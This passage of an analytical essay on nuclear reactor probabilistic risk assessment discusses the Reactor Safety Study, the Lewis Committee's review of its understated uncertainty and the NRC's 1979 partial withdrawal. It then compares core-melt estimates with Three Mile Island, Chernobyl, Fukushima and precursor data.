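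The published safety case was stronger than one would think from that number, because it had several arguments to fall back on. Mangano and Steven Giddings first argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, black holes made by cosmic rays should already have caused visible harm, unless they could quickly lose their electric charge, which they apparently could not do under current physics. If that was also wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

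If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. But arguments can have common causes of failure, just as pumps can. If a tenth of that 1% comes from a misunderstanding that affects all three, the chance that all three are flawed is about 1 in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report should not settle whether the collider was safe. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the report's argument was 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

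### Are the added terms just guesses?

Ord and colleagues replace the calculated probability of disaster with an estimate that depends mostly on two probabilities nobody has calculated, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and the probability of disaster if it is. They admit that "we really have very little idea" what the second probability is, and this is the most serious difficulty with their method.

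In the two-pump example, the estimate depends heavily on how bad a flaw the analyst assumes. Pipes break once in 1,000 years, so a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 means that the cooling fails every time a pipe breaks. A 1% chance of a flaw that bad multiplies the overall probability by fifty. A more ordinary flaw would be a shared cause behind 10% of pump failures, which raises the risk to 1.2 in a million. A 1% chance of that flaw raises the overall probability by only 5%.

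Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an analysis is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than lower, because when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They answer that nobody knows of a way for the pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This works for pencils, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism has to be before it counts. A black hole that fails to decay is more plausible than a pencil that ends the world, but physicists would disagree about how much more.

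The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to accept an estimate. In the two-pump example, the true risk is no more than about double the calculated 2 in 10 million only if the chance of a flaw times the risk given a flaw is below 2 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the yearly risk given a flaw must be below 1 in 50,000. Engineers can debate that figure by asking which flaws are possible and what each would do.

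However wrong the Reactor Safety Study was, 300 reactor-years without a core melt made a frequency far above 1 in 100 per reactor-year unlikely. Suppose an engineer in 1978 gave the study a 10% chance of a serious flaw and assumed that, if it was flawed, the true frequency was 1 in 100, about the highest frequency consistent with the record. The overall probability of a melt would be about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 21 times the study's figure. Replacing 1 in 100 with 1 in 302, the average estimate from a uniform prior, would lower it to about 1 in 2,700.

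## How uncertain the answer was: the Lewis Committee's review

The 10% chance of a flaw in that last example is an outsider's guess. Rasmussen's team estimated its own uncertainty as an error factor of 5 on its accident probabilities. The Lewis Committee's most important finding was that this factor was too small.

### How ranges combine

Two numbers define the lognormal distributions that the team used for nearly every uncertain input: the median *m* and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm. Since the logarithm follows a bell curve, 5% of its values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

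error factor = e^(1.645σ).

An error factor of 5 corresponds to σ = 0.98, and an error factor of 10 to σ = 1.40.

When analysts multiply independent lognormal quantities, as they do at an AND gate, the medians multiply and the values of σ² add. Three failure probabilities that each have an error factor of 5 give a product with an error factor of about 16. This is well below 125, the product of the three error factors, because the three probabilities are unlikely to all be near the tops of their ranges at once.

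Adding the frequencies of accident sequences narrows the range, because an overestimate of one can cancel an underestimate of another. If five equally frequent sequences each have an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile of their total is only about four times its median. No exact formula gives the distribution of such a sum, so the team needed random sampling. This cancelling helps explain why the study reported an error factor of 5 when many of its components had error factors of 10.

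Both calculations assume that the analyst's errors are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose two identical pumps each have a median failure probability of 0.01 with an error factor of 5. If the computer draws a separate value for each pump, the mean probability that both fail is 2.6 in 10,000. But the analyst probably took both estimates from the same record, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the other. Drawing one value and using it for both raises the mean to 6.8 in 10,000, and the 95th percentile from about 10 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000. This effect is separate from common cause failures, because the pumps still fail independently for any given failure probability.

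### Why the width changes the mean

The mean of a lognormal distribution is *m* × e^(σ²/2), so it rises with the width even if the median stays put. Here is what happens to the core melt estimate if 1 in 20,000 is the median. The last column updates each distribution for the 300 reactor-years without a core melt:

| Error factor | Mean divided by median | 95th percentile | Mean | Mean after 300 clean reactor-years |
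|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,400 | 1 in 12,900 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 5,500 |

If 100 reactors run for 40 years, the expected number of core melts is 0.3 with an error factor of 5 and 1.7 with an error factor of 30, because a larger error factor raises the mean even when the median stays the same. So a reviewer who accepts the median but thinks the error factor is too small is also implying, perhaps without meaning to, that the country should expect more core melts.

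The record of 300 reactor-years without a melt limits this effect. With an error factor of 30, most of the mean comes from frequencies so high that a melt would probably have occurred in that time. Updating on the record therefore cuts the mean by more than half, whereas with an error factor of 5 it hardly changes the mean.

### Why Congress wanted a review

The Atomic Energy Commission had started the study partly to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, thought people were making too much of the results. He complained in *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that supporters of the act had used the study to help pass the act and had treated the findings as an assurance that nuclear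 power was safe.

Udall held hearings in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to have a new group, including critics, rewrite the study's summary, which he believed had misled readers about how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were. The Commission refused, saying that the summary recorded the views of the people who wrote it and that a second one would not change that. It offered an independent review instead.

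Lewis and colleagues had to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the comments on it, examine the state of the method, and advise whether regulators should use it. The seven members were:

- Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who chaired the group
- Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory
- Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had run reactor safety research for the government
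- Walter Loewenstein of EPRI, the power industry's research institute
- William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency
- Frank von Hippel of Princeton University
- Fredrik Zachariasen of the California Institute of Technology

The Commission wanted a mixture of people who had criticised the study, praised it or taken no position, but the committee was not fully independent. Saul Levine, who had directed the study with Rasmussen, recruited Lewis, and the two of them redrafted the charter and drew up the list of members. In May 1978, while the review was still under way, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on, arguing that other members had stronger prior leanings, in both directions, and that excluding everyone with experience of a subject would leave no one worth consulting. These ties may have influenced the report, but it was still critical of the study.

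### Too high or too low?

After a year of work and 12 meetings, the committee could not tell whether the study's core melt probability was too high or too low. It was certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated", but it could not say by how much. It thought an error factor of 5 was too small and had no time to calculate a better one.

The committee could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, because it had found large errors in both directions and had no common scale for comparing them. The team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Those choices raised the estimate. The team's weak treatment of common cause failures and possible gaps in its analysis probably lowered it.

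Some of the understated uncertainty came from sparse data. In places the team had derived a distribution from only a few observations, or applied records from ordinary industrial equipment to the extreme conditions of a reactor accident. The committee accepted using such data but wanted the resulting uncertainty carried through to the end of the calculation.

The committee named three uncertainties that the team did not carry through its analysis: in the control-rod calculation, where taking a geometric mean had hidden a millionfold disagreement; in some of the ways a containment building could fail; and in the effects of radiation on health.

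The team also applied its results from two plants to 100 plants without widening the uncertainty range. Peach Bottom, one of the two, had a device that automatically stopped certain pumps if the reactor failed to shut down after a transient. The study calculated that this device made a core melt in that situation ten times less likely. Many reactors did not have one in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

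In its earthquake analysis, the team assumed that an earthquake would have to disable two safety systems to melt the core. It calculated the chance of that for a pair of systems but forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs. A plant with ten such systems has 45 pairs, so this kind of mistake can make the estimated risk far too low. The committee concluded that nobody had yet analyzed earthquakes well enough to dismiss them, but not that they were a major risk.

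Design defects were harder to include. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington state twisted apart in a fairly low wind in 1940. On the DC-10 airliner, a baggage door failure buckled a partition that carried the plane's hydraulic lines. Records of failed cables or valves would not have revealed either defect. Lewis and colleagues did not know how much such defects added to the chance of a core melt, but they listed several that inspectors had found in reactors, including electrical equipment that could not withstand the steam and heat of the accident it was meant to control.

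The number of deaths was uncertain too. The team assumed that a dose of 510 rads would kill half the people who received it if they got good supportive care. Experts the committee consulted put the figure anywhere from 400 to 600, which would roughly double the early deaths at the low end and halve them at the high end. If hospitals could give only minimal treatment, there would be about three times as many early deaths. The study's range for cancers went up to three times its central estimate, but the committee thought it should go up to about five times, and at most ten, to cover most of the disagreement among specialists.

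Not every mistake mattered. Some of the team's data did not look lognormal, and in some graphs all the observations lay on one side of the fitted curve. The committee calculated that the poor fit would rarely make an answer wrong by more than a factor of two or three. The team had also moved 10% of each release category's probability into the neighbouring categories. The committee called this "plain wrong", but noted that it had raised the estimated risk, and that critics would have made much more of the error if it had lowered the estimate.

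The committee was also not troubled by the study's use of medians. Some readers had mistaken them for means and concluded that the predicted failure rates were lower than they were. Lewis and colleagues thought this should never have become a major issue, since anyone who knows the median and width of a lognormal distribution can work out the mean. That is correct, but the committee had just concluded that the published width was wrong, which left readers with no way to make the conversion.

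### A report nobody could check

The study was nearly a foot thick, with no index and no continuous page numbering. Members who tried to trace a calculation had to go from the main report to one appendix and then another. About thirty pages on common cause failures appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix, and a second appendix referred readers to both without mentioning that they were identical.

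The committee treated this as a serious failing because outside specialists could not follow the work well enough to check it. Peer review would have been difficult anyway, because much of the country's relevant expertise was inside the nuclear industry and reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version. Many of the comments were about whether nuclear power was acceptable, and some were too poor to be useful. Part of the Commission's staff had developed what the committee called a "siege mentality", and good criticism was overlooked along with the bad.

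One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and reported that 34 remained in the final version. The committee found its own examples, including the team's reply to a comment about groundwater. The team had written that radioactive strontium from a melted core would reach a small river at well below the permitted concentration. The committee calculated from the study's own figures that the concentration would be ten times the limit.

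The team had also defended fault trees with A. E. Green's comparison of predicted and observed failure rates. It had not mentioned that the successful predictions were for simple things such as meters and switches, whose reliability depended on a single part with a known failure rate. Such predictions barely test a fault tree, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. The study had little other evidence of this kind.

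The executive summary drew the harshest criticism. Most policymakers and members of the public who read any of the study read only this part, and the committee thought it was written to reassure them. It compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes, air travel and hurricanes, but included too little about later cancers or the uncertainty. Reviewers had asked the team to label the deaths as "early" and to show where its curves changed from experience to extrapolation, but the team did neither. The committee would have preferred the Commission to publish such comparisons separately.

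The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety, went further and accused the team of dishonesty. It had obtained memos by a team member, E. Gilbert, about quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that builders follow a plant's design. Gilbert wrote that the team could either collect only evidence that the checks worked or examine the defects that inspectors had found. He recommended the second approach, but the final report left out a long section on the subject. He later told the committee that omitting the section had been the right decision because opponents could have misused the facts.

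The committee rejected the accusation but strongly disapproved of the team for even considering the first approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the report. Even if nobody was dishonest, Gilbert's reason for the omission is bad, because readers needed to know how often inspectors found defects in order to judge the error bounds.

### What the committee wanted to keep

Despite all this, Lewis and colleagues considered the study a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accidents available. They rejected the view that event trees and fault trees were fundamentally flawed, because the trees are simply a way of applying logic. The problems were in the data, statistics and models that analysts put into them.

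The committee wanted the Commission to use PRA more, and faster. The study had found that transients, small pipe breaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, yet three years later the Commission still wasn't giving them enough priority in its research or regulation. The committee recommended using event trees and fault trees to choose research projects, direct inspections, reassess old rules and evaluate new designs.

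The committee was much more cautious about absolute estimates, which give the probability of an accident or a system failure. In general, it advised the Commission to calculate these for parts of a plant only where the data were adequate and analysts could quantify the uncertainty. Where the data were poor, analysts could still map the possible accidents and perhaps set bounds, but nobody should press them for numbers they could not estimate.

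### Critics before and after

Lewis had reached a similar view in 1975, when he chaired a group of 12 physicists, chemists and engineers, including Budnitz and von Hippel, that studied reactor safety for the American Physical Society. Their summary is in Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*. They lacked the resources to evaluate the draft study's probabilities independently, but they thought its trees could be useful for comparing accident sequences. They had no confidence in the absolute values of the probabilities, based on their experience with other very low probabilities. They also estimated substantially larger long-term consequences than the draft did for the same releases of radioactivity.

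According to The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974), a joint report by the Union and the Sierra Club put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at over 400 times the draft's figure. If this refers to how often cores melt, it cannot be right. Four hundred times the draft's 1 in 20,000 is 1 in 50 per reactor-year, and at that rate the chance of 300 reactor-years without a melt is about 0.2%. The claim is harder to rule out if it refers to frequency and harm combined.

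The Union of Concerned Scientists published its full review, *The risks of nuclear power reactors*, in 1977. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reported the group's forecast of over 14,000 deaths from reactor accidents by 2000 if the country built a large number of plants. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the review, expected one to three major accidents by then. The review's preface mentions plans for as many as 1,000 large reactors by 2000. Steady growth from about 70 reactors to 1,000 would have produced some 12,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that gives 0.6 core melts, or up to 3 at the top of the study's range. So if Kendall meant core melts, the two sides disagreed little about how often they would happen and much more about how much harm they would cause. If he meant only melts with a large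 release of radioactivity, their estimates of frequency were much further apart.

EPRI, the power industry's research institute, compared the committee's review with its own earlier ones. It agreed with the committee on most issues, but not on whether the study's results were too high or too low. It calculated that they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at most, and said the mean was most likely 12 times too high. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (Erdmann and Kelly, 1979), a later EPRI report, also describes a new analysis of the scram system in pressurised water reactors, which found the study's estimate about ten times too pessimistic. The Lewis Committee had thought that the risk from transients without scram was probably higher than the study estimated.

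A limit of 4 can cover only the errors that EPRI's analysts had thought of, so it doesn't resolve some committee members' worry that the study had missed accident paths. EPRI also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. This result is more telling, because the industry had good reason to defend the study's precision, yet it quantified a fault that the committee had only been able to describe.

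### What the Commission withdrew

The Commission responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. In a 1975 press release, the Commission had called the study an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It had also said that someone living near a plant had one chance in five billion per year of being killed by a reactor accident.

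The Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute values uncritically in regulation or public policy. It also said it no longer regarded the "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accident" as reliable.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not withdraw the study or reject the method. It expected its staff to keep using parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough, and it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Wellock calls the commission's statement a "partial rejection", which seems fair.

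Hendrie enclosed the instructions to the staff, which turned the difference between absolute and relative estimates into rules:

- **Comparisons with other dangers.** The staff could not use the study's overall results without indicating how uncertain they were. They also had to note the difficulty of being highly confident in an estimate far below the limit set by experience, which was von Hippel's objection.
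- **Ranking accidents.** The staff could estimate the relative importance of accident sequences or plant features that were similar enough for poor data not to invalidate the comparison.
- **Failure probabilities of systems.** The staff could not estimate absolute values without adequate data. They also had to quantify the uncertainty or show that the analysis was conservative.
- **Regulatory decisions.** The study's probabilities could not be the main basis for any decision. The staff could use them to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the committee's criticisms.
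- **Consequences.** The staff could not base a licensing decision about a particular site on the study's model of deaths and damage until someone had refined and tested it. They could use it for comparisons, but not as the main basis for a review.

The staff also had to find out how much past licensing decisions had relied on the study. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would also receive the Lewis Committee's report and the policy statement.

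The condition about similarity is the most important part of these rules, because a comparison can be less certain than an absolute estimate. Suppose two accident sequences each have an error factor of 10. If the errors are unrelated, the ratio between the two frequencies has an error factor of 26, so the comparison is less certain than either estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio's error factor falls to 2.8. The comparison is more certain than either estimate only when the correlation is above 0.5.

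Two sizes of pipe break at the same plant probably meet that condition. They rely on similar pumps, and if the estimated failure rates for those pumps are all ten times too low, correcting them makes both sequences ten times more frequent and leaves their order the same. A pipe break and a fire have much less in common, so an analyst who ranks one above the other needs almost as much confidence in the absolute numbers as someone who adds them up. The committee wanted the Commission to set its research priorities partly by rankings like these.

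In the television discussion five days after the statement, Lewis said that nuclear power was not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear" about its safety as before. Kendall took the statement to mean that the industry could no longer call reactors proven safe. John Taylor, a vice president of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, did not think the Commission had withdrawn its endorsement, and expected it to use the techniques more effectively. The Commission's staff seem to have read the statement more as Kendall did. According to the NRC retrospective, Tom Murley, who later ran the office that regulates reactors, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

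## What reactor experience says about the estimates

Ten weeks after the Commission told its staff not to rely on the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors worldwide have since run long enough, and had enough accidents, to allow a rough check of the forecasts.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania. Bartel describes what followed:

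1. The reactor shut down as intended, but decay heat kept warming the coolant.
2. The backup feedwater pumps delivered no water, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Ambiguous instruments hid this from the operators for several minutes.
3. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out steam. It should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
4. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant.
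5. They misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the core needed.
6. The remaining coolant began to boil, and steam made the main circulation pumps vibrate. Soon after five o'clock the operators began shutting those down too. The fuel overheated and some of it melted.

The containment held, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

In the study's terms, a transient had become a small loss of coolant, which human error had turned into a core melt. The study had ranked transients, small losses of coolant and human error as important, but its event trees for Surry included no sequence in which operators turned off needed pumps after misreading a meter. The trees would not have fitted Three Mile Island exactly, because its reactor was designed by a different company and had different steam generators.

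Bartel also credits the study with predicting that the containment would confine the damage, which is only partly right. The study was too pessimistic about what happens after a core melts. Rasmussen's team assumed that a molten core would always escape the building eventually, but at Three Mile Island the melted fuel never left the reactor vessel.

The accident also raised doubts about the study's estimate of the total core-melt frequency, which was 1 per 20,000 reactor-years. US plants had run for roughly 350 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one melt in that time was 1.7% at the study's estimate and 16% at a frequency of 1 in 2,000. A melt was therefore about nine times as likely at the higher frequency, which is substantial evidence from a single event but not enough to settle which frequency is closer to the truth.

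### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl is much weaker evidence about the study because its reactors were designed differently from American ones. The reactor destroyed by a steam explosion and fire there, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 used graphite to slow its neutrons, and its power could surge when its cooling water boiled. American plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the reactor and to slow neutrons, and they tend to lose power when the water boils.

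The Chernobyl accident is better evidence against verbal assurances. Before it happened, B. A. Semenov, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety division, called a serious loss-of-coolant accident "practically impossible" in reactors of this type. He is quoted in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Semenov may have been right about loss of coolant, since the accident began with a surge of power.

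Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, had six light-water reactors of an American design. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The operating reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 15 metres high hit the plant, whose original designers had allowed for 3.1 metres.

The plant had 13 backup diesel generators, and the water disabled all but one. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates what an analyst would have concluded by treating the generators as independent. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, the chance that exactly 12 fail is

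13 × (0.1)¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 85 billion.

Suppose that a tsunami high enough to flood all the generators comes once in 1,000 years. The chance of losing them all is then about 1 in 1,000 a year, however reliable each generator is. No real analyst would have assumed that the generators' failures were fully independent.

The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima melted because there was no power to cool them. The Reactor Safety Study had identified the loss of all AC power as an important possible cause of a core melt, though US regulators did not issue a rule on it until 1988. The worst error at Fukushima was in the estimate of the tsunami.

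The study had also analysed reactors one at a time. If one tsunami can melt three cores, adding up the risks of individual reactors may give the right average number of meltdowns, but it does not show how likely several are to happen at once.

The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant. One of its four external power lines survived, and its operators kept the reactors under control. An analyst who counts only core melts would record no event at Daini that day.

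### Counting core melts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the world's total at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026, with 415 reactors in operation. The observed frequency of core melts depends on which accidents and which reactors an analyst includes:

| What the analyst counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All significant melts at commercial reactors on Raju's list | 8 | 20,551 | 1 in 2,600 |
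| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 20,551 | 1 in 4,100 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,551 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Light-water reactors only, from the five melts | 4 | about 16,400 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Since 1989, from the five melts | 3 | about 15,500 | 1 in 5,200 |
| Since the end of 2012 | 0 | about 5,300 | probably below 1 in 1,800 |

The light-water row assumes that these reactors account for four fifths of the world's reactor-years. Restricting the count to them leaves the melt rate unchanged, because it removes Chernobyl, which is a fifth of the melts, and a fifth of the reactor-years. The last row gives only an upper limit, calculated with the rule of three.

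Raju's longer list adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kg of fuel, well short of the 1% of a power reactor's core that a common definition requires. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts only three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one accident. The industry's count gives a frequency less than half of Raju's.

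The definition matters even more for lesser accidents. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates a 14% chance of an accident at level 7, the highest on the international scale, in a random five-year period, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above.

A single accident can also change the observed frequency substantially. By the start of March 2011, the world's reactors had accumulated about 14,600 reactor-years of operation and two core melts, or one per 7,300 reactor-years. The three melts at Fukushima that month raised the frequency to one per 2,900.

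Raju considers it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident. That is true for the average number of melts per reactor-year, because all three reactors contributed to the total operating time. But a standard test of whether a forecast was too low assumes independent events, and the three melts had one cause. Counting them separately has a large effect on the test. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of five or more independent melts in 20,551 reactor-years would be 0.4%, while the chance of three or more independent accidents would be 8.5%.

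The world's record suggests, though not conclusively, that the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too low. The observed rate of 1 in 4,100 is about five times higher, almost exactly at the pessimistic end of the range that Rasmussen's team gave. This fits the Lewis Committee's complaint that the range was too narrow, but most of the reactors counted were outside the United States, and Rasmussen's team did not claim that its study covered them.

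Robert Budnitz, who served on that committee, judged the study more favorably in 2015. Bartel quotes him as saying that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". A factor of five is perhaps close enough to justify that description of a first attempt. But it would matter to a regulator planning for 100 reactors over 40 years, because it raises the expected number of core melts from 0.2 to 1.

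### Were later estimates too optimistic?

Raju mainly criticized the much lower figures that companies had given for reactors in India. Areva estimated the chance of core damage in its EPR design at 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year, and Westinghouse estimated it at 1 in 2 million for the AP1000. Indian officials gave a figure of 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

To test the estimates, Raju began with a uniform prior over accident frequencies and updated it on eight accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability of each frequency λ is proportional to λⁿe^(−λ*T*). If all reactors were alike, the chance that the true frequency was as low as Areva's figure would be about 5 in 10²⁴.

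Reactors are not all alike, so Raju also assumed that the accident frequency fell exponentially as the industry gained experience. This raised the chance to 3 in 10¹⁶, or to 1 in 10¹¹ if Fukushima is counted as one accident. Raju concluded that the companies' figures were inconsistent with the record even if safety had steadily improved.

These probabilities are far too small to take literally, and Raju warns against treating the simpler model's results as precise. The model with improvement also assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the average frequency in Raju's data, so this assumption largely rules it out before the data are considered. None of the eight accidents happened in one of the new designs. The record rules out such low frequencies for the reactors that have run so far, but it can neither refute nor confirm them for a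 new design.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measures accidents by cost instead of core damage. It covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 and concentrates on those that cost at least $20 million. These became less frequent, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, and the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

The most expensive accidents, however, had become a larger share of the total. After 1980, the chance that an accident cost more than *x* fell in proportion to *x*^(−0.55), so an accident ten times as expensive was only about 3.5 times as rare. With a distribution like this, the theoretical average cost is infinite, and one accident can dominate the total, as Fukushima did with nearly 60% of the cost of all 174. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) had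 compared an earlier set of 99 events with PRA results and found that PRA underestimated the frequency of those costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

A PRA could thus be roughly right about how often cores melt and still leave out most of the damage. Many expensive accidents damage no fuel, so the cost figures do not directly test estimates of core melt frequency.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette also forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. By the World Nuclear Association's count, no such accident has happened since. The forecast implied about a 45% chance of no such accident by the end of 2026, so this is hardly evidence against it.

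PRA specialists have replied that such comparisons ignore the limited scope of most analyses, which often cover only failures inside the plant, or only normal operation. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use the total, because earthquakes and floods can still happen at a plant whose published estimate omits them.

They can also point to improvements after each accident. Three Mile Island led plants to adopt full control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and their own PRAs. Fukushima pushed designers towards reactors that can remove decay heat for long periods without alternating current. These changes probably made older accident records less relevant, but core melts are too rare to measure how much.

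### Learning from accidents that stopped short

Precursors are far more common than core melts, so analysts can use them to look for a change in risk. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis Committee had recommended more study of such events. Programme staff screen the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong, and use a PRA model to calculate how close each event came to core damage.

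The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* distinguishes two calculations. If an initiating event has happened, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that failed with it. If equipment was broken but not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while the equipment was broken.

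The two-pump cooling system from earlier can illustrate both. Pipes break once in 1,000 years, and cooling then fails with probability 0.0002. Suppose inspectors find that pump A has been broken for six months. Its failure probability for that period becomes 1, so cooling would fail if either pump B or the valve failed, with probability 0.0101. The increase in the chance of core damage is

0.0005 × (0.0101 − 0.0002) ≈ 5 in a million,

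where 0.0005 is the chance of a pipe break in six months. If a pipe had really broken while pump A was out of action, the conditional probability would have been 0.0101, about 1 in 100.

The NRC generally counts a broken component as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. It calls an event "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000. For initiating events the threshold is sometimes higher, which screens out routine shutdowns.

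Analysts can also add up the conditional probabilities of core damage for all the precursors and divide by the total reactor-years over the same period. The result is an estimate of core damage frequency based on many events instead of one or two meltdowns.

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017) describes the first results, which the NRC published in June 1982. Its analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a probability of 1, and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second.

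The industry reanalysed the 52 events and agreed with the NRC about Three Mile Island, where the core had melted, but its probabilities for all the others were lower. Its figure for Browns Ferry was less than 1% of the NRC's, and its figures for the ten worst events averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, made the same comparison for ten serious inspection findings since 2000, got an average of 12.7%, and concluded that the gap had barely narrowed.

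That comparison is misleading because the early average includes Three Mile Island at 100%. The other nine events must have averaged only about 2%, so the gap shrank from roughly fiftyfold to eightfold. Part of the remaining gap may come from how Lochbaum chose the events. If two analysts both make errors and someone selects the cases one of them rated worst, that analyst's estimates will tend to look high. Still, the NRC and the industry were analysing the same known events at the same plants, and an eightfold disagreement is large for a calculation in which much of the accident has already happened.

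Recent precursors have been less serious. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 10 in 2024 and 74 in the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Only two of the 74 were important, both losses of outside power, but they account for about 65% of the decade's total risk from precursors. The number of precursors is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common, and they were involved in 16 precursors in three years, equal to the previous record.

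Hunter takes the lack of any significant upward trend as a sign that oversight is working, but this is weak evidence, because one more bad event could have changed the total considerably. For fiscal year 2025, the NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial plant had met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence.

Precursors provide the best evidence that plants have become safer. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) found that the estimated US core damage frequency fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Their average from 1980 onwards was about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and they thought recent experience supported figures below 1 in 10,000, perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000. Two of the four researchers, Wheatley and Sornette, had written the more critical paper on costs three years earlier.

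This check is only partly independent of PRA, because the events are real but the probability that each would have led to core damage comes from the same kind of model. If the model leaves out a way for an event to get worse, the precursor estimate will be too low as well. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that the NRC's models had left out 30% of the more important US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

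For Japan, South Korea and India combined, the estimated frequency is about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year without the Fukushima events and about 1 in 740 with them. Around nine tenths of the estimated risk therefore came from one tsunami, and counting precursors, such as smaller failures at other plants, would not have revealed that risk.

### Newer estimates and current use

NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 reanalysis of five plants, gave lower figures than the Reactor Safety Study for failures inside the plant. Adding fires and earthquakes reversed the comparison at Surry, and at Peach Bottom the result depended on whose earthquake estimates the team used:

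| Estimated core damage frequency per reactor-year | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| NUREG-1150, failures inside the plant | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
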